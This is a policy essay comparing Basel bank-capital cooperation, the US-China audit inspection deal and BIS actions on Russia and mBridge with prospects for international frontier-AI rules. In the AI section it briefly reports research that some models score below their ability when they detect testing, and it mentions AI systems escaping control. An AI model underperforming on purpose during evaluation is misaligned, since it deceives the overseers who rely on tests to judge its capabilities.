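The timing is harder to defend. The regulators proposed no starting date and asked the public to suggest one. The final vote was still pending on 1 December 2026, nearly four years after the Committee's deadline. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that day that she expected it by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

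Banks have lobbied over the rule throughout. *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the industry now broadly supports the rule but still wants changes, for instance to the treatment of unused credit lines. If a customer has 1,000 left on a credit card, the new rule would count 100 of it as a loan for which the bank needs capital. The current rule counts none of it, because the bank can cancel the card at any time. Regulators doubt that banks would do so in a crisis. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has filed a lawsuit accusing Bowman of meeting the heads of large banks in secret to manipulate the proposals. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules are not final. No court has ruled on the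 accusation.

The two sides in Washington are arguing about banks and borrowers at home, and neither side's argument depends on what China does. Bowman says excessive requirements hold back lending, and Senator Elizabeth Warren says the plan ignores weaknesses in the financial system.

### Other late starters

Europe was late as well. The EU planned to apply most of the package from January 2025, and Britain, which now makes its own rules, from January 2027. Both postponed parts of it while they waited to see what the United States would do, because neither wanted its banks to face stricter trading rules than American banks did. In December 2025 the Committee rated Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). China got the top grade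 for both in 2019.

Most members had caught up by then. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the new rules on credit risk and operational risk, and the output floor, were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions. The oversight body's March 2026 figure of about 75% isn't directly comparable, because it covers all the outstanding reforms and includes members about to start. In its interim report of October 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *regulatory monitoring*, the Financial Stability Board likewise found that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation" of post-crisis reforms in general.

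### Did China slow down after 2018?

The trade war between the United States and China began in 2018, and the United States tightened its controls on technology exports over the following years. If this had made China less willing to follow common banking rules, it would probably have adopted them more slowly or less faithfully than before.

Before 2018, China put the original Basel III capital rules into force on the Committee's schedule and earned top grades for those and for its liquidity rules. It earned two more top grades in November 2019, more than a year into the trade war. Those two grades are weak evidence that China kept to the standard as rivalry grew, because officials had probably drafted much of the rules' text before the trade war started.

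The 2023 capital rules are better evidence of whether China changed course, because it issued them after five years of tariffs and a year after Washington sharply restricted sales of advanced chips. They took effect in January 2024, a year after the Committee's deadline, so China was slower than in 2013, when it was on time.

China put the final standards into effect earlier than most other members. The Basel Committee reported that they came into effect in more than 40% of member jurisdictions in the 12 months to October 2025. If about 80% had the main parts in effect by the end of that period, only about 40% had them at the beginning, and China was one of these. China's one-year delay is weak evidence of political resistance, because most members took longer.

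China's early start does not prove that its rules match the standard. In late 2025 the Committee had only just begun to review members' versions of the final reforms, and China could have departed from Basel in ways that reviewers would mark down, as the EU did.

A single country's timetable also doesn't show what would have happened without the trade war. China might have been on time, or the rivalry might even have helped by giving Chinese banks more reason to look respectable to the foreign regulators who still dealt with them. But the dates do show that China did not abandon the Basel reforms or replace them with its own standard when relations with the United States got worse.

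### Did China's banks simply have little to lose?

One could object that China complied because it was easy to, and that the Americans and Europeans would have done the same if their banks had been in the same position. The first point is largely right for the original Basel III, since China's big banks could already meet the new requirements.

But European banks also had capital to spare. In its reply to reviewers, the EU stressed that every bank in the sample would still be well capitalised after correcting for Europe's deviations from the standard. The EU deviated anyway, because it wanted to protect lending to small firms and had long given government debt special treatment. So spare capital is not enough to make a government comply. Compliance also depends on which borrowers the rule would hurt and whether they, or the banks, can persuade the legislature.

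The United States offers a cleaner test, since the rivalry with China persisted while the cost of the rules changed. The largest American bank groups needed about $860 billion of common equity in mid-2025. The higher estimate for the 2023 proposal was a 19% increase, or about $163 billion. Morgan Stanley analysts put the big banks' spare capital at $175 billion, cash.ch reports. These figures don't cover exactly the same banks or dates, but they suggest that the 2023 proposal would have used up nearly all the spare capital, which shareholders hoped banks would lend out or spend on buying back shares. The Basel part of the 2026 plan would add about $12 billion to requirements, and the rest of the package would more than offset that. The industry fought the 2023 proposal for years and broadly supports the 2026 plan.

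Cost and lobbying therefore predict compliance better than rivalry does, at least in this small group of countries. China fits this pattern too, since it took extra time over the original rules and the rules on loss-absorbing debt when complying looked expensive.

It is less certain that the final reforms were easy for China to adopt. By 2023 its property market had collapsed and its banks were earning thinner margins on their lending. The largest banks still held common equity well above the requirement on average, so they probably had room to absorb an increase, but smaller banks had less. China's adoption would be better evidence of commitment than anything it did in 2013 if the new rules noticeably raised smaller banks' requirements, but it would be very weak evidence if the rules lowered them.

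China could also help its banks without changing the Basel text. The EU wrote its small-business discount into law, where reviewers could find it and calculate its effect. China's leniency over bad loans props up the same capital ratios, but the peer review does not cover it, so ranking countries by grade penalizes governments that deviate openly. The gap between China's grade and Europe's therefore overstates the difference in how strictly they treated their banks. This does not show that China was the worse offender, because American and European banks also have ways of putting off losses.

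Daniel Drezner argued that a large market lets a government refuse standards it dislikes. This older theory explains the United States and the EU better than it explained China. These two dominant markets got the two lower grades. According to the World Economic Forum, they were home to 22 of the 30 banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system in 2014, and China was home to three.

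China's position has changed since the 2010s. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025) reports that regulators moved ICBC, China's largest bank, into a higher capital bracket for global banks in 2025, together with Bank of America. The standards now require ICBC to hold more capital than before, and China has more power to resist them. If Drezner is right about large markets, China's good record from the 2010s may be a poor guide to how it will treat the next standard.

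## Where national security entered financial cooperation

China adopted the final Basel reforms despite its rivalry with Washington, but bank capital is an easy subject for rivals because risk weights reveal nothing of military use. Financial cases in which a government fears for its secrets or its sanctions are harder tests of cooperation. American inspectors sought access to Chinese auditors' files for more than a decade before getting it in 2022. That same year, the BIS cut off Russia's central bank, and in 2024 it left a payments project it had built with China's central bank and others.

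### A decade of refusals

When a company lists its shares in New York, an accounting firm has to audit its accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firm. Congress set up the board in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which are the contracts, bank confirmations and notes that show how the auditor checked the company's figures. The board does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but it had been unable to do so in any meaningful way in China for more than a decade, according to the US Treasury's *Report on Protecting United States Investors from Significant Risks from Chinese Companies*.

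Audit work papers are more sensitive than anything the Basel Committee's reviewers asked for, which was mostly published rules and totals for groups of banks. A work paper covers one company and can name its customers, suppliers and sites, which could matter if the company is a state-owned oil producer or sells to the army.

China-based auditors, including the local firms of the "Big Four" accounting networks, argued that handing over their papers would break Chinese law and might disclose state secrets, according to Conventus Law's *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors based in China*. An auditor who can't tell in advance what officials will regard as secret has good reason to withhold every file, even those that contain no real secrets.

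The argument failed twice in 2014. In January a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the Big Four's Chinese firms suspended from auditing US-traded companies for six months. In May a Hong Kong court rejected Ernst & Young's claim that secrecy law prevented it from giving information to the city's securities regulator, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Impact of Chinese State Secrecy Laws on Foreign-Listed Companies* (2014). The suspension never took effect because the firms settled the following year. *Accessing Foreign Audit Work Papers and the Conflicting Non-U.S. Laws Defense* (Luo, 2015) traces how far Congress had extended the SEC's power over foreign work papers by then, but this power applied to accountants, who could not change Chinese law.

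Around 2012, American officials completed a first round of visits to observe how China inspects its auditors. James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, hoped for a "major breakthrough" in the next talks, according to China Economic Review's *US sees "breakthrough" in auditing China*. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013, but American access to audit papers remained restricted.

### A penalty for the companies

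Congress then moved the penalty from the auditors to the Chinese companies that used them. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which the Federal Register dates to 18 December 2020, works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors there.
2. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those auditors, and these companies must disclose more about themselves, including any government influence over them.
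3. After three such years in a row, the SEC bans trading in their shares.

The board made its first finding against China in December 2021. It listed 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC later identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* put the number of companies facing a ban at roughly 200, with a combined market value of $1–2 trillion.

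The law gave the American regulators little room to bargain. They could not accept only some of the files in exchange for a concession on another issue, because a finding of incomplete access would keep the law's countdown going, whatever the diplomats preferred.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which oversees China's stock markets, and the Ministry of Finance. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three main terms:

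- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff see complete work papers and may keep information as needed.
- They may interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB may pass what it learns, including restricted data, to the SEC for use in enforcement cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*. For some restricted data, the SEC's *Statement of Protocol* describes a "view only" procedure, in which inspectors can read the unredacted material but not take it away. This is a sensible compromise when a government worries more about where copies end up than about an inspector reading the document.

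### What the inspectors saw in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, reviewing four audits by each. They chose from the kinds of audits that China had refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

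A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), published that December, reports that the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing, delivered two large batches of documents on time, and produced witnesses when the inspectors wanted them. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information that led the inspectors to add another audit to their list. In October, during the inspections, the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The inspectors still finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned.

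The PCAOB was judging an agreement it had negotiated, so its word alone is not enough, but its findings make the account more believable. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Inspectors would probably have found fewer if someone had cleaned up the files first. The board described such rates as normal for a first inspection anywhere.

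A serious deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its work, but the company's accounts may still be right. We also can't infer much about Chinese audits in general from eight audits chosen partly because they looked risky or because China had guarded them. However, the two firms held 40% of the market for auditing US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and the board expected to have inspected firms holding 99% of that market by the end of 2023.

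China did open files that it had long refused to show, but it is harder to know what was missing from them. Companies could keep sensitive details out of what they gave their auditors. Some of the most sensitive companies could also put future audit papers out of inspectors' reach by leaving the American market. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still ask for papers from these companies' earlier audits, but would in time lose access to new ones.

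The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said in a statement that the access China agreed to was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". An agency has reason to credit the legislature that oversees it, but the timing supports her. Ten years of talks and lawsuits had produced very little, and the agreement came 20 months after the law. The threat probably also worked because the companies wanted to keep their American listings and Beijing wanted at least most of them to do so.

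In the United States, Congress set the penalty and a technical agency judged whether China had avoided it. Two regulators signed the agreement for China. They probably had approval from higher up to open the files of state-owned companies, but there is no public record of who gave it.

### Access that China has to keep granting

The 2022 result could be reversed. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that inspectors had received the access they needed, "at least in 2022", and would need the same access in later years, according to CCH. In December 2022, the same month the PCAOB lifted its finding, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB can issue a new finding at any time if China obstructs it.

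The inspections have continued through several changes of leadership at the PCAOB. In 2023 it planned to examine the audits of about a dozen companies, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Taipei Times (2023). One was Didi, a ride-hailing company that China's internet regulator had fined the year before for breaking data-security and other rules. If the plan went ahead, American officials read the audit files of a company whose data handling Beijing had treated as a national security matter.

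Some inspections have led to penalties. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* attributes two cases against PwC firms to what inspectors learned in 2022. In July 2025, the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The bar ended the firm's business with US-listed clients. The firm and its partner also agreed to pay $75,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*.

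That September the board's acting chair, George Botic, gave a speech emphasising trust and cooperation on audits involving China, as summarised in King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks* (2025). The PCAOB (2026) later published a new inspection report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm, dated 29 January 2026.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first mainland visit by a PCAOB head since the agreement. He also met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. According to the Chinese readout, carried in Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026), they had an in-depth discussion about continuing the cooperation.

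Caixin reports that the US side, by contrast, repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that continued full access was essential. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the trip came as Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement. The agreement has lasted four years while the two governments fought over tariffs and chips, but either could still end it.

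### Beijing as gatekeeper

China tightened its control over data during the audit dispute. Its Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, about a year before the agreement. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without approval from the Chinese authorities.

The Chinese authorities handed over the audit files themselves, so the law did not keep them closed. The CSRC began helping with American document requests in April 2022, before the agreement, and later arranged for the witnesses to appear. But a foreign regulator can no longer settle such a matter with the company alone, even a cooperative one, because the company needs Beijing's permission. The old secrecy rules had much the same effect, but only for documents that might be secret. Article 36 can cover even an ordinary loan file,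 because it applies based on who is asking for the data and where it is stored.

What this means for banks is less clear. The law does not define a law-enforcement authority, and a bank supervisor that can fine banks might count as one. Suppose a Chinese bank's London branch has lent heavily to a Chinese property developer, and the British supervisor wants to know how much the whole bank has lent to that developer. The branch can show its own books, but the head office's file is in Beijing, and if the supervisor counts as a law-enforcement authority, the bank needs approval before sending it. Supervisors have agreements for sharing such information, like the one that helped ICBC get into the United States, so the bank will often get approval. But in a banking crisis, even a few days' delay could do damage.

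Little public evidence shows how often the data law has delayed foreign bank supervisors. The IMF's last assessment team did not get all the lending data it wanted from China, but it is unclear whether the law contributed to this. The law is much less likely to hinder the Basel Committee's peer reviews, because they need few figures on individual banks.

### Russia loses access in two weeks

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 10 March the BIS announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The BIS is both a bank and a meeting place for central banks, so Russia lost financial services and contact with other officials.

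The BIS gave sanctions as its reason for suspending the Bank of Russia. A spokeswoman said the BIS was following them "as applicable" and would not let anyone use it to get around them, according to Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022). On this account, the important decision was political, because governments had imposed the sanctions and the BIS complied. The National Bank of Ukraine had also asked the BIS to act, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*. The appeal may have helped, but the sanctions would have been a strong enough reason without it.

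Russia is most likely still a formal member of the Basel Committee but can't take part. The Committee has its own membership, but the BIS hosts it, so a ban from all BIS meetings and activities should in practice keep Russian officials out of its work. The BIS described the ban as a loss of access and did not announce that Russia had lost its membership.

The Committee had invited Russia to join at the same time as China. The BIS made no complaint about Russia's bank rules when it suspended the Russian central bank's access, and neither a good review grade nor better rules could have prevented or ended the suspension. While suspended, Russia can keep Basel standards in its own law, but it has no say in new ones, and foreign experts are unlikely to check how it applies the existing ones.

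China has kept its seat on the Basel Committee despite tariffs and chip controls, but it could lose the seat within weeks if a war over Taiwan led to sanctions like those on Russia. Excluding China would be harder for the BIS than excluding Russia was, because without China, home to the world's largest bank, the Committee would set standards for a much smaller share of global banking. Other members might therefore act more slowly. In 2022, though, the BIS excluded Russia before it knew how doing so would affect bank supervision.

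### A payments project the BIS left

The third case, Project mBridge, is less clear-cut. International payments often pass through a chain of banks. Many are in dollars and so pass through banks that must obey American law, which allows Washington to block a payment between two foreign companies. mBridge was an attempt to build a shorter route. Central banks would issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared electronic ledger, and commercial banks would use these to pay each other directly. A Thai bank could then pay a Chinese bank without using dollars or an American bank.

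The BIS started Project mBridge in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. By June 2024 it had a basic version that could carry real payments. Each of the four founding partners ran a computer that checked transactions, and the project had its own legal framework and rulebook, according to the BIS's *Project mBridge reached minimum viable product stage*. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined the same month. Another 31 institutions were observers, according to Central Banking's *BIS to hand over Project mBridge to central banks*.

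On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, who then ran the BIS, told a conference in Madrid that the BIS was leaving the project. He said it had been so successful that "we have graduated out", according to remarks Finadium relayed from *The Banker*, a trade magazine. He denied that the BIS was leaving because of failure or politics, and said the partners could carry on by themselves.

Carstens was answering a question about sanctions. BRICS, a group that includes Russia and China, had just held a summit where members discussed their own payment system, called BRICS Bridge. He said that "mBridge is not the 'BRICS bridge'" (Fintech News Singapore, *BIS exits Project mBridge*) and rejected the idea that mBridge could help BRICS countries get around sanctions (Zawya, *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge*).

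Others doubted this. Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024) notes that the BIS left Project mBridge after President Vladimir Putin described the underlying technology as a way around sanctions and a possible threat to the dollar, and that China had supplied the most important technology. Kitco's *BIS withdraws from Project mBridge after BRICS lauded its potential* (2024) links the exit directly to the platform's potential to help Russia. The Digital Pound Foundation's *BIS Departure from mBridge* leaves open whether the move was strategic or political.

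Carstens's explanation is plausible, since the BIS sees its innovation arm as a catalyst, not the operator of a payment system, and had to hand the project over at some point. But the project's maturity does not explain the date very well. The platform had been able to carry real payments for only about four months, and the announcement came days after a wave of publicity about sanctions. The BIS had promised in 2022 not to help anyone evade sanctions, so it had a strong reason to leave in late 2024 even if nobody asked it to. Politics probably affected at least the timing, but it is unclear whether any government pressed the BIS to go.

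The BIS's exit may have done little to support the sanctions, because the remaining partners kept the technology and said they would continue. By leaving, the BIS protected its reputation, but it left China and its partners to set the rules without it and could no longer argue within the group for checks on who used the platform.

### When pressure opens a file

The audit agreement shows that a government may open files it has called secret if keeping them closed would cause large enough economic losses. It doesn't show that enough market pressure will make a government concede on any issue. Sanctions threatened Russia with far greater losses than a delisting would have caused China, and Russia did not end the war. China was giving up much less, because most of the audit files probably contained little that would help an enemy, and the companies Beijing worried about most could leave New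 York. Beijing would have been less willing to share a list of missile suppliers.

China could also end the audit threat by complying. The PCAOB stated exactly what it wanted to see, tested whether it could see it, and then lifted its finding. Russia had no technical concession to offer the BIS, because the dispute was not about bank supervision. The worry about mBridge was what other countries might later do with the platform, and China could not resolve that by disclosing documents.

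Washington had leverage because it controlled access to the stock market that Chinese companies wanted to use. China has no similar leverage over American companies' audit files, and the same method would not have worked on a company that did not want foreign investors. The 2020 law also made the threat of a trading ban more believable, because a regulator's finding would trigger the ban without a new vote in Congress.

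Three cases can't establish a general rule, particularly as all three made headlines and quieter refusals to share information may not have. They do suggest that regulators can keep cooperating through a trade war, and in the audit case they gained access during one. But politicians decided how far the regulators could go, and Russia's regulators could do nothing to keep their place once a war had brought sanctions.

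## How frontier AI differs from banking as a subject for shared rules

Politicians mostly left bank capital rules to the regulators, probably because they saw little military use in them. The US and Chinese governments both expect frontier AI to matter for military power, which makes each more wary of what the other gains from an agreement. AI also differs from banking in practical ways, such as what a reviewer needs to see and what a country gets for complying, though some of these differences are smaller than they look.

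### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to worry about what a partner might later do with the benefits of a deal. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it better off, if its partner would gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the formula Grieco used for this. In simpler letters it is:

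U = V − k(W − V)

U is the deal's value to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. Suppose the state gains 4 and its rival gains 6. The deal is then worth 4 − 2k to the state, so the state accepts only if k is below 2. The deal is worth 3 at k = 0.5 and −2 at k = 3, although the state gains 4 in both cases.

Grieco thought that k is above zero even between allies. That fits the first Basel accord, which was partly meant to stop allied countries from undercutting each other's banks. But k should be much higher when governments think a subject affects national security. If common capital rules help Chinese banks slightly more than American ones, the United States loses some banking business. If an AI agreement helps China slightly more, American officials may fear that the difference will lead to better Chinese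 cyberweapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI could upset the balance of power and might have winner-take-all effects. In that case a small gap today could become a large one, so W − V would grow along with k. Nobody has measured k for either government, so the formula can't predict what they will sign.

Lieshout found a flaw in the formula that matters a good deal for AI. The formula compares a deal with zero, but a state should compare it with what would happen without a deal. For example, a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

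With k = 3, the deal above is worth −2. If both governments expect to lose 5 in an unregulated race, having no deal is worth −5 to each, so the deal is better. But if one government expects to win the race, gaining 10 while its rival loses 10, having no deal is worth 10 − 3(−10 − 10) = 70 to that government, and it will refuse almost any deal.

So a lot depends on whether governments think they can win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no government can count on winning a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its rival may keep up by spying, as the Soviet Union did when the United States built the atomic bomb, and a state falling behind may attack before it is too late. Restraint would then be in everyone's interest. This is a good answer to Grieco if the premises hold, but a government that trusts its own security and doubts that its rival would attack has no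 reason to accept it.

### Two leading states or many

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied to Grieco that worries about relative gains generally weaken as the number of states grows, because a state that gains less than its partner may still pull ahead of the others.

To see how this could work, extend the formula to include a third state that stays outside the deal and gains nothing. The first state directs a share *s* of its worry at its partner and the rest at the outsider, so its rivals' average gain, weighted by worry, is 6*s*. The deal is now worth 4 − k(6*s* − 4) to the first state. If *s* is two-thirds or less, the gap no longer counts against the deal, however high k is. If *s* is 90%, the state accepts as long as k is below about 2.9, a limit only slightly more lenient than before.

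Mosher (2003) objected in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions, so the argument is not settled. Even if Snidal is right, his reply suits banking better than AI. The Basel Committee has more than two dozen member jurisdictions, and American banks compete with European and Japanese banks as well as Chinese ones. Ding (2025) writes in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the United States and China together account for most of the world's progress in AI. Other countries matter too, especially the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But they matter as suppliers, and that does not make the United States worry less about China.

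Having only two leaders in frontier AI can make cooperation easier. Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier when a group is small enough for its members to notice a broken promise. But they can notice one only if they have a good way to measure whether promises are kept.

### A measure both sides would trust

An auditor can check that a bank's accounts balance, but *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent. Lenders also charge a bank more when they doubt its soundness, whereas investors don't constantly reprice an AI company based on its safety.

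Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to count. Very large training runs need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. But compute is a poor guide to danger over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Some of the fall comes from better training methods that need less calculation, so a fixed limit on compute would let through increasingly capable models.

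Officials could instead test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks. This is closer to what they care about, but according to research Mehta cites, some models score below their ability when they detect that they are being tested. Loans don't change in response to being examined, although banks do tidy up their books before a reporting date.

Governments could begin with a rough AI measure, as bank regulators did with risk weights. Those weights are estimates, and banks gamed them, but the Committee kept using them while it repaired the worst faults. However, even a rough capital ratio starts from audited sums of money. Mehta admits that a critic could describe the AI measures in the paper as "estimates layered on estimates", and rivals who already distrust each other would have a lot to argue about in such measures.

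### What a reviewer would have to see

The officials who reviewed China's capital rules needed the regulations and some totals for groups of banks. To check whether an AI company is following a safety rule, reviewers might want its test results, details of its security and access to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, whereas copying a bank's loan file only reveals information about its customers. Security details are almost as sensitive, because a description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief.

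Limiting reviewers' access to a model protects secrets but makes the review less useful. Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing in full only when an independent tester has complete access to the model. If the tester can only send it questions from outside, the hour counts for a fifth, so a foreign team that spent 500 hours this way would get credit for 100. Mehta chose these fractions for illustration, but two governments negotiating inspections would still have to weigh secrecy against the usefulness of the review.

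Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could allow closer inspection of large training runs without compromising secrets. The American inspectors who gained access to Chinese audit files in 2022 used a "view only" procedure for some of the data. That works for documents, because a reader remembers only part of what they see, but it would be much riskier for model weights, because a single leak gives away the whole model.

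Even exchanges about safety research can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several risks: the research may make AI systems more capable in general, it may touch on other strategic technologies, and contact between researchers may give a hostile government an opening to do harm.

Secrecy is a good argument against inspecting laboratories, but a review like the one China passed in 2013 would avoid nearly all of that problem. Reviewers could compare American and Chinese written rules on, say, testing models before release or reporting accidents, without seeing any models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes standards for procedures, such as plans for responding to incidents, as the best fit for a group that includes both countries.

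A Basel-style review of AI rules may have little to compare, because the Basel programme counts only binding rules. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) described China's AI rules as strict and binding but aimed mainly at controlling information. The United States relied largely on voluntary commitments. Mehta reports that it revoked its main executive order on AI safety in 2025 and adopted a deregulatory policy. Reviewers using the Basel method would find few federal safety rules to grade in the United States, and much of what they reviewed in China would concern censorship. Both governments would first have to write the rules they wanted reviewed.

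Outsiders would also learn little about what AI companies do from a good grade for a country's AI rules. Baoshang Bank was lending to its own owner while China's capital rules had the Basel Committee's top grade, and an AI company could similarly ignore a well-written testing rule.

### What China would get for complying

Chinese banks had reason to want a good reputation abroad, since it could help them get licences and cheaper funding. Chinese AI companies have less to gain from one, because the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, and proof that a Chinese model is safe would not remove those concerns. A reliable model may even be more useful to an army than an unreliable one. If Beijing thinks the restrictions will stay whatever it does, it has little reason to accept burdensome rules to win American approval.

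Governments could deliberately create a reward for joining a common regime. Ho and colleagues propose giving participating countries access to AI technology or computing power. They also suggest that members could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards.

Chips and computing power are an unattractive reward to offer a rival because they increase W, the other side's gain, which a government with a high k counts as a loss. An import certificate looks more promising, especially if third countries require it. A Chinese company might accept testing to win customers in Brazil or Indonesia, even if passing didn't open the US market to it, and an American company might accept it for the same customers. This would give Washington and Beijing a reason to comply without either doing the other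 a favour, but Brazil and Indonesia would have to be willing to turn away popular products that lacked the certificate.

### Who suffers when it goes wrong

When a bank fails, its own country usually pays first. China had rescued its big banks twice before it joined the Committee, so it had good reason to want them to hold more capital. AI can do damage further from the country where it was developed. Ho and colleagues worry about people using models to develop dangerous chemicals or attack infrastructure anywhere in the world. The developer's home country gets most of the revenue but bears only part of the risk, so national rules are likely to be too weak. That makes a common standard more valuable, but it also gives each government a reason to cheat on it.

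This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Bank failures also cross borders, which is why the Basel Committee exists. And if a developer lost control of an AI system, the first victims might well be in its own country. Officials who believed that would have much the same motive as a bank supervisor, whatever they thought of their rival. Ho and colleagues note that safety could be a shared interest of the major powers, but that even experts disagree about how serious the dangers are.

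Bank regulators had fewer doubts, because they had watched banks fail. Central banks could also limit the damage by lending to banks in trouble. Mehta points out that no such remedy exists if an AI system with harmful goals spreads. An AI agreement might therefore have to be working before the kind of disaster that persuaded governments to agree on bank capital rules.

### Civilian and military uses of one model

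Unlike a capital ratio, a general-purpose AI model has military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a military unit exploit them. Sensitive Chinese companies could avoid future audit inspections by leaving the American stock market, but China can't remove a general-purpose model's military uses before letting foreigners test it.

Rivals can cooperate even on subjects of military importance. Ding notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations. Few subjects were more secret, and the two countries were at least as hostile to each other as the United States and China are now.

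The Soviet nuclear precedent supports sharing advice on AI accidents more than it supports opening AI laboratories to rivals. A device that prevents a warhead from going off by accident doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Some AI safety work, such as agreeing on whom to call after an accident, likewise doesn't make a model more capable. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a weapon.

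### Regulators without much power

The officials who attend the Basel Committee can usually carry out what they promise. China's banking regulator, for example, could correct its own rules by issuing notices.

AI has no comparable set of officials yet. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that most would need wider powers and more staff to set standards. China had no formal institute then, but organisations such as the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology did some of the same work. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses more narrowly on standards, innovation and demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Mehta says it cannot require companies to report incidents.

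China's banking regulator was not especially strong when it joined the Committee, so governments don't need a mature regulator to start talking. But China's regulator did have legal authority over the banks, while the AI institutes mostly depend on companies' goodwill. A government that regards AI as vital to its security will hesitate to give technical staff authority over the technology.

### Rules that go out of date

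The Committee took years to complete Basel III, and some members still have not fully implemented it. Banks changed during that time, but a loan in 2026 is much like a loan in 2010. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change over weeks or months. The International Organization for Standardization, a private body that already publishes AI standards, typically revises a standard every five years. On that schedule, a standard agreed just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be due for revision in 2027.

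Not all rules for AI need to be updated quickly. A duty to report a serious accident within a few days makes sense whatever the latest model can do, though Mehta would review the reporting form every year and add an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. But the threshold for which models need strict controls goes out of date quickly. If changing it required consensus, as it would in Basel, a government whose companies benefit from the old threshold could hold up the change.

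### Plans borrowed from finance

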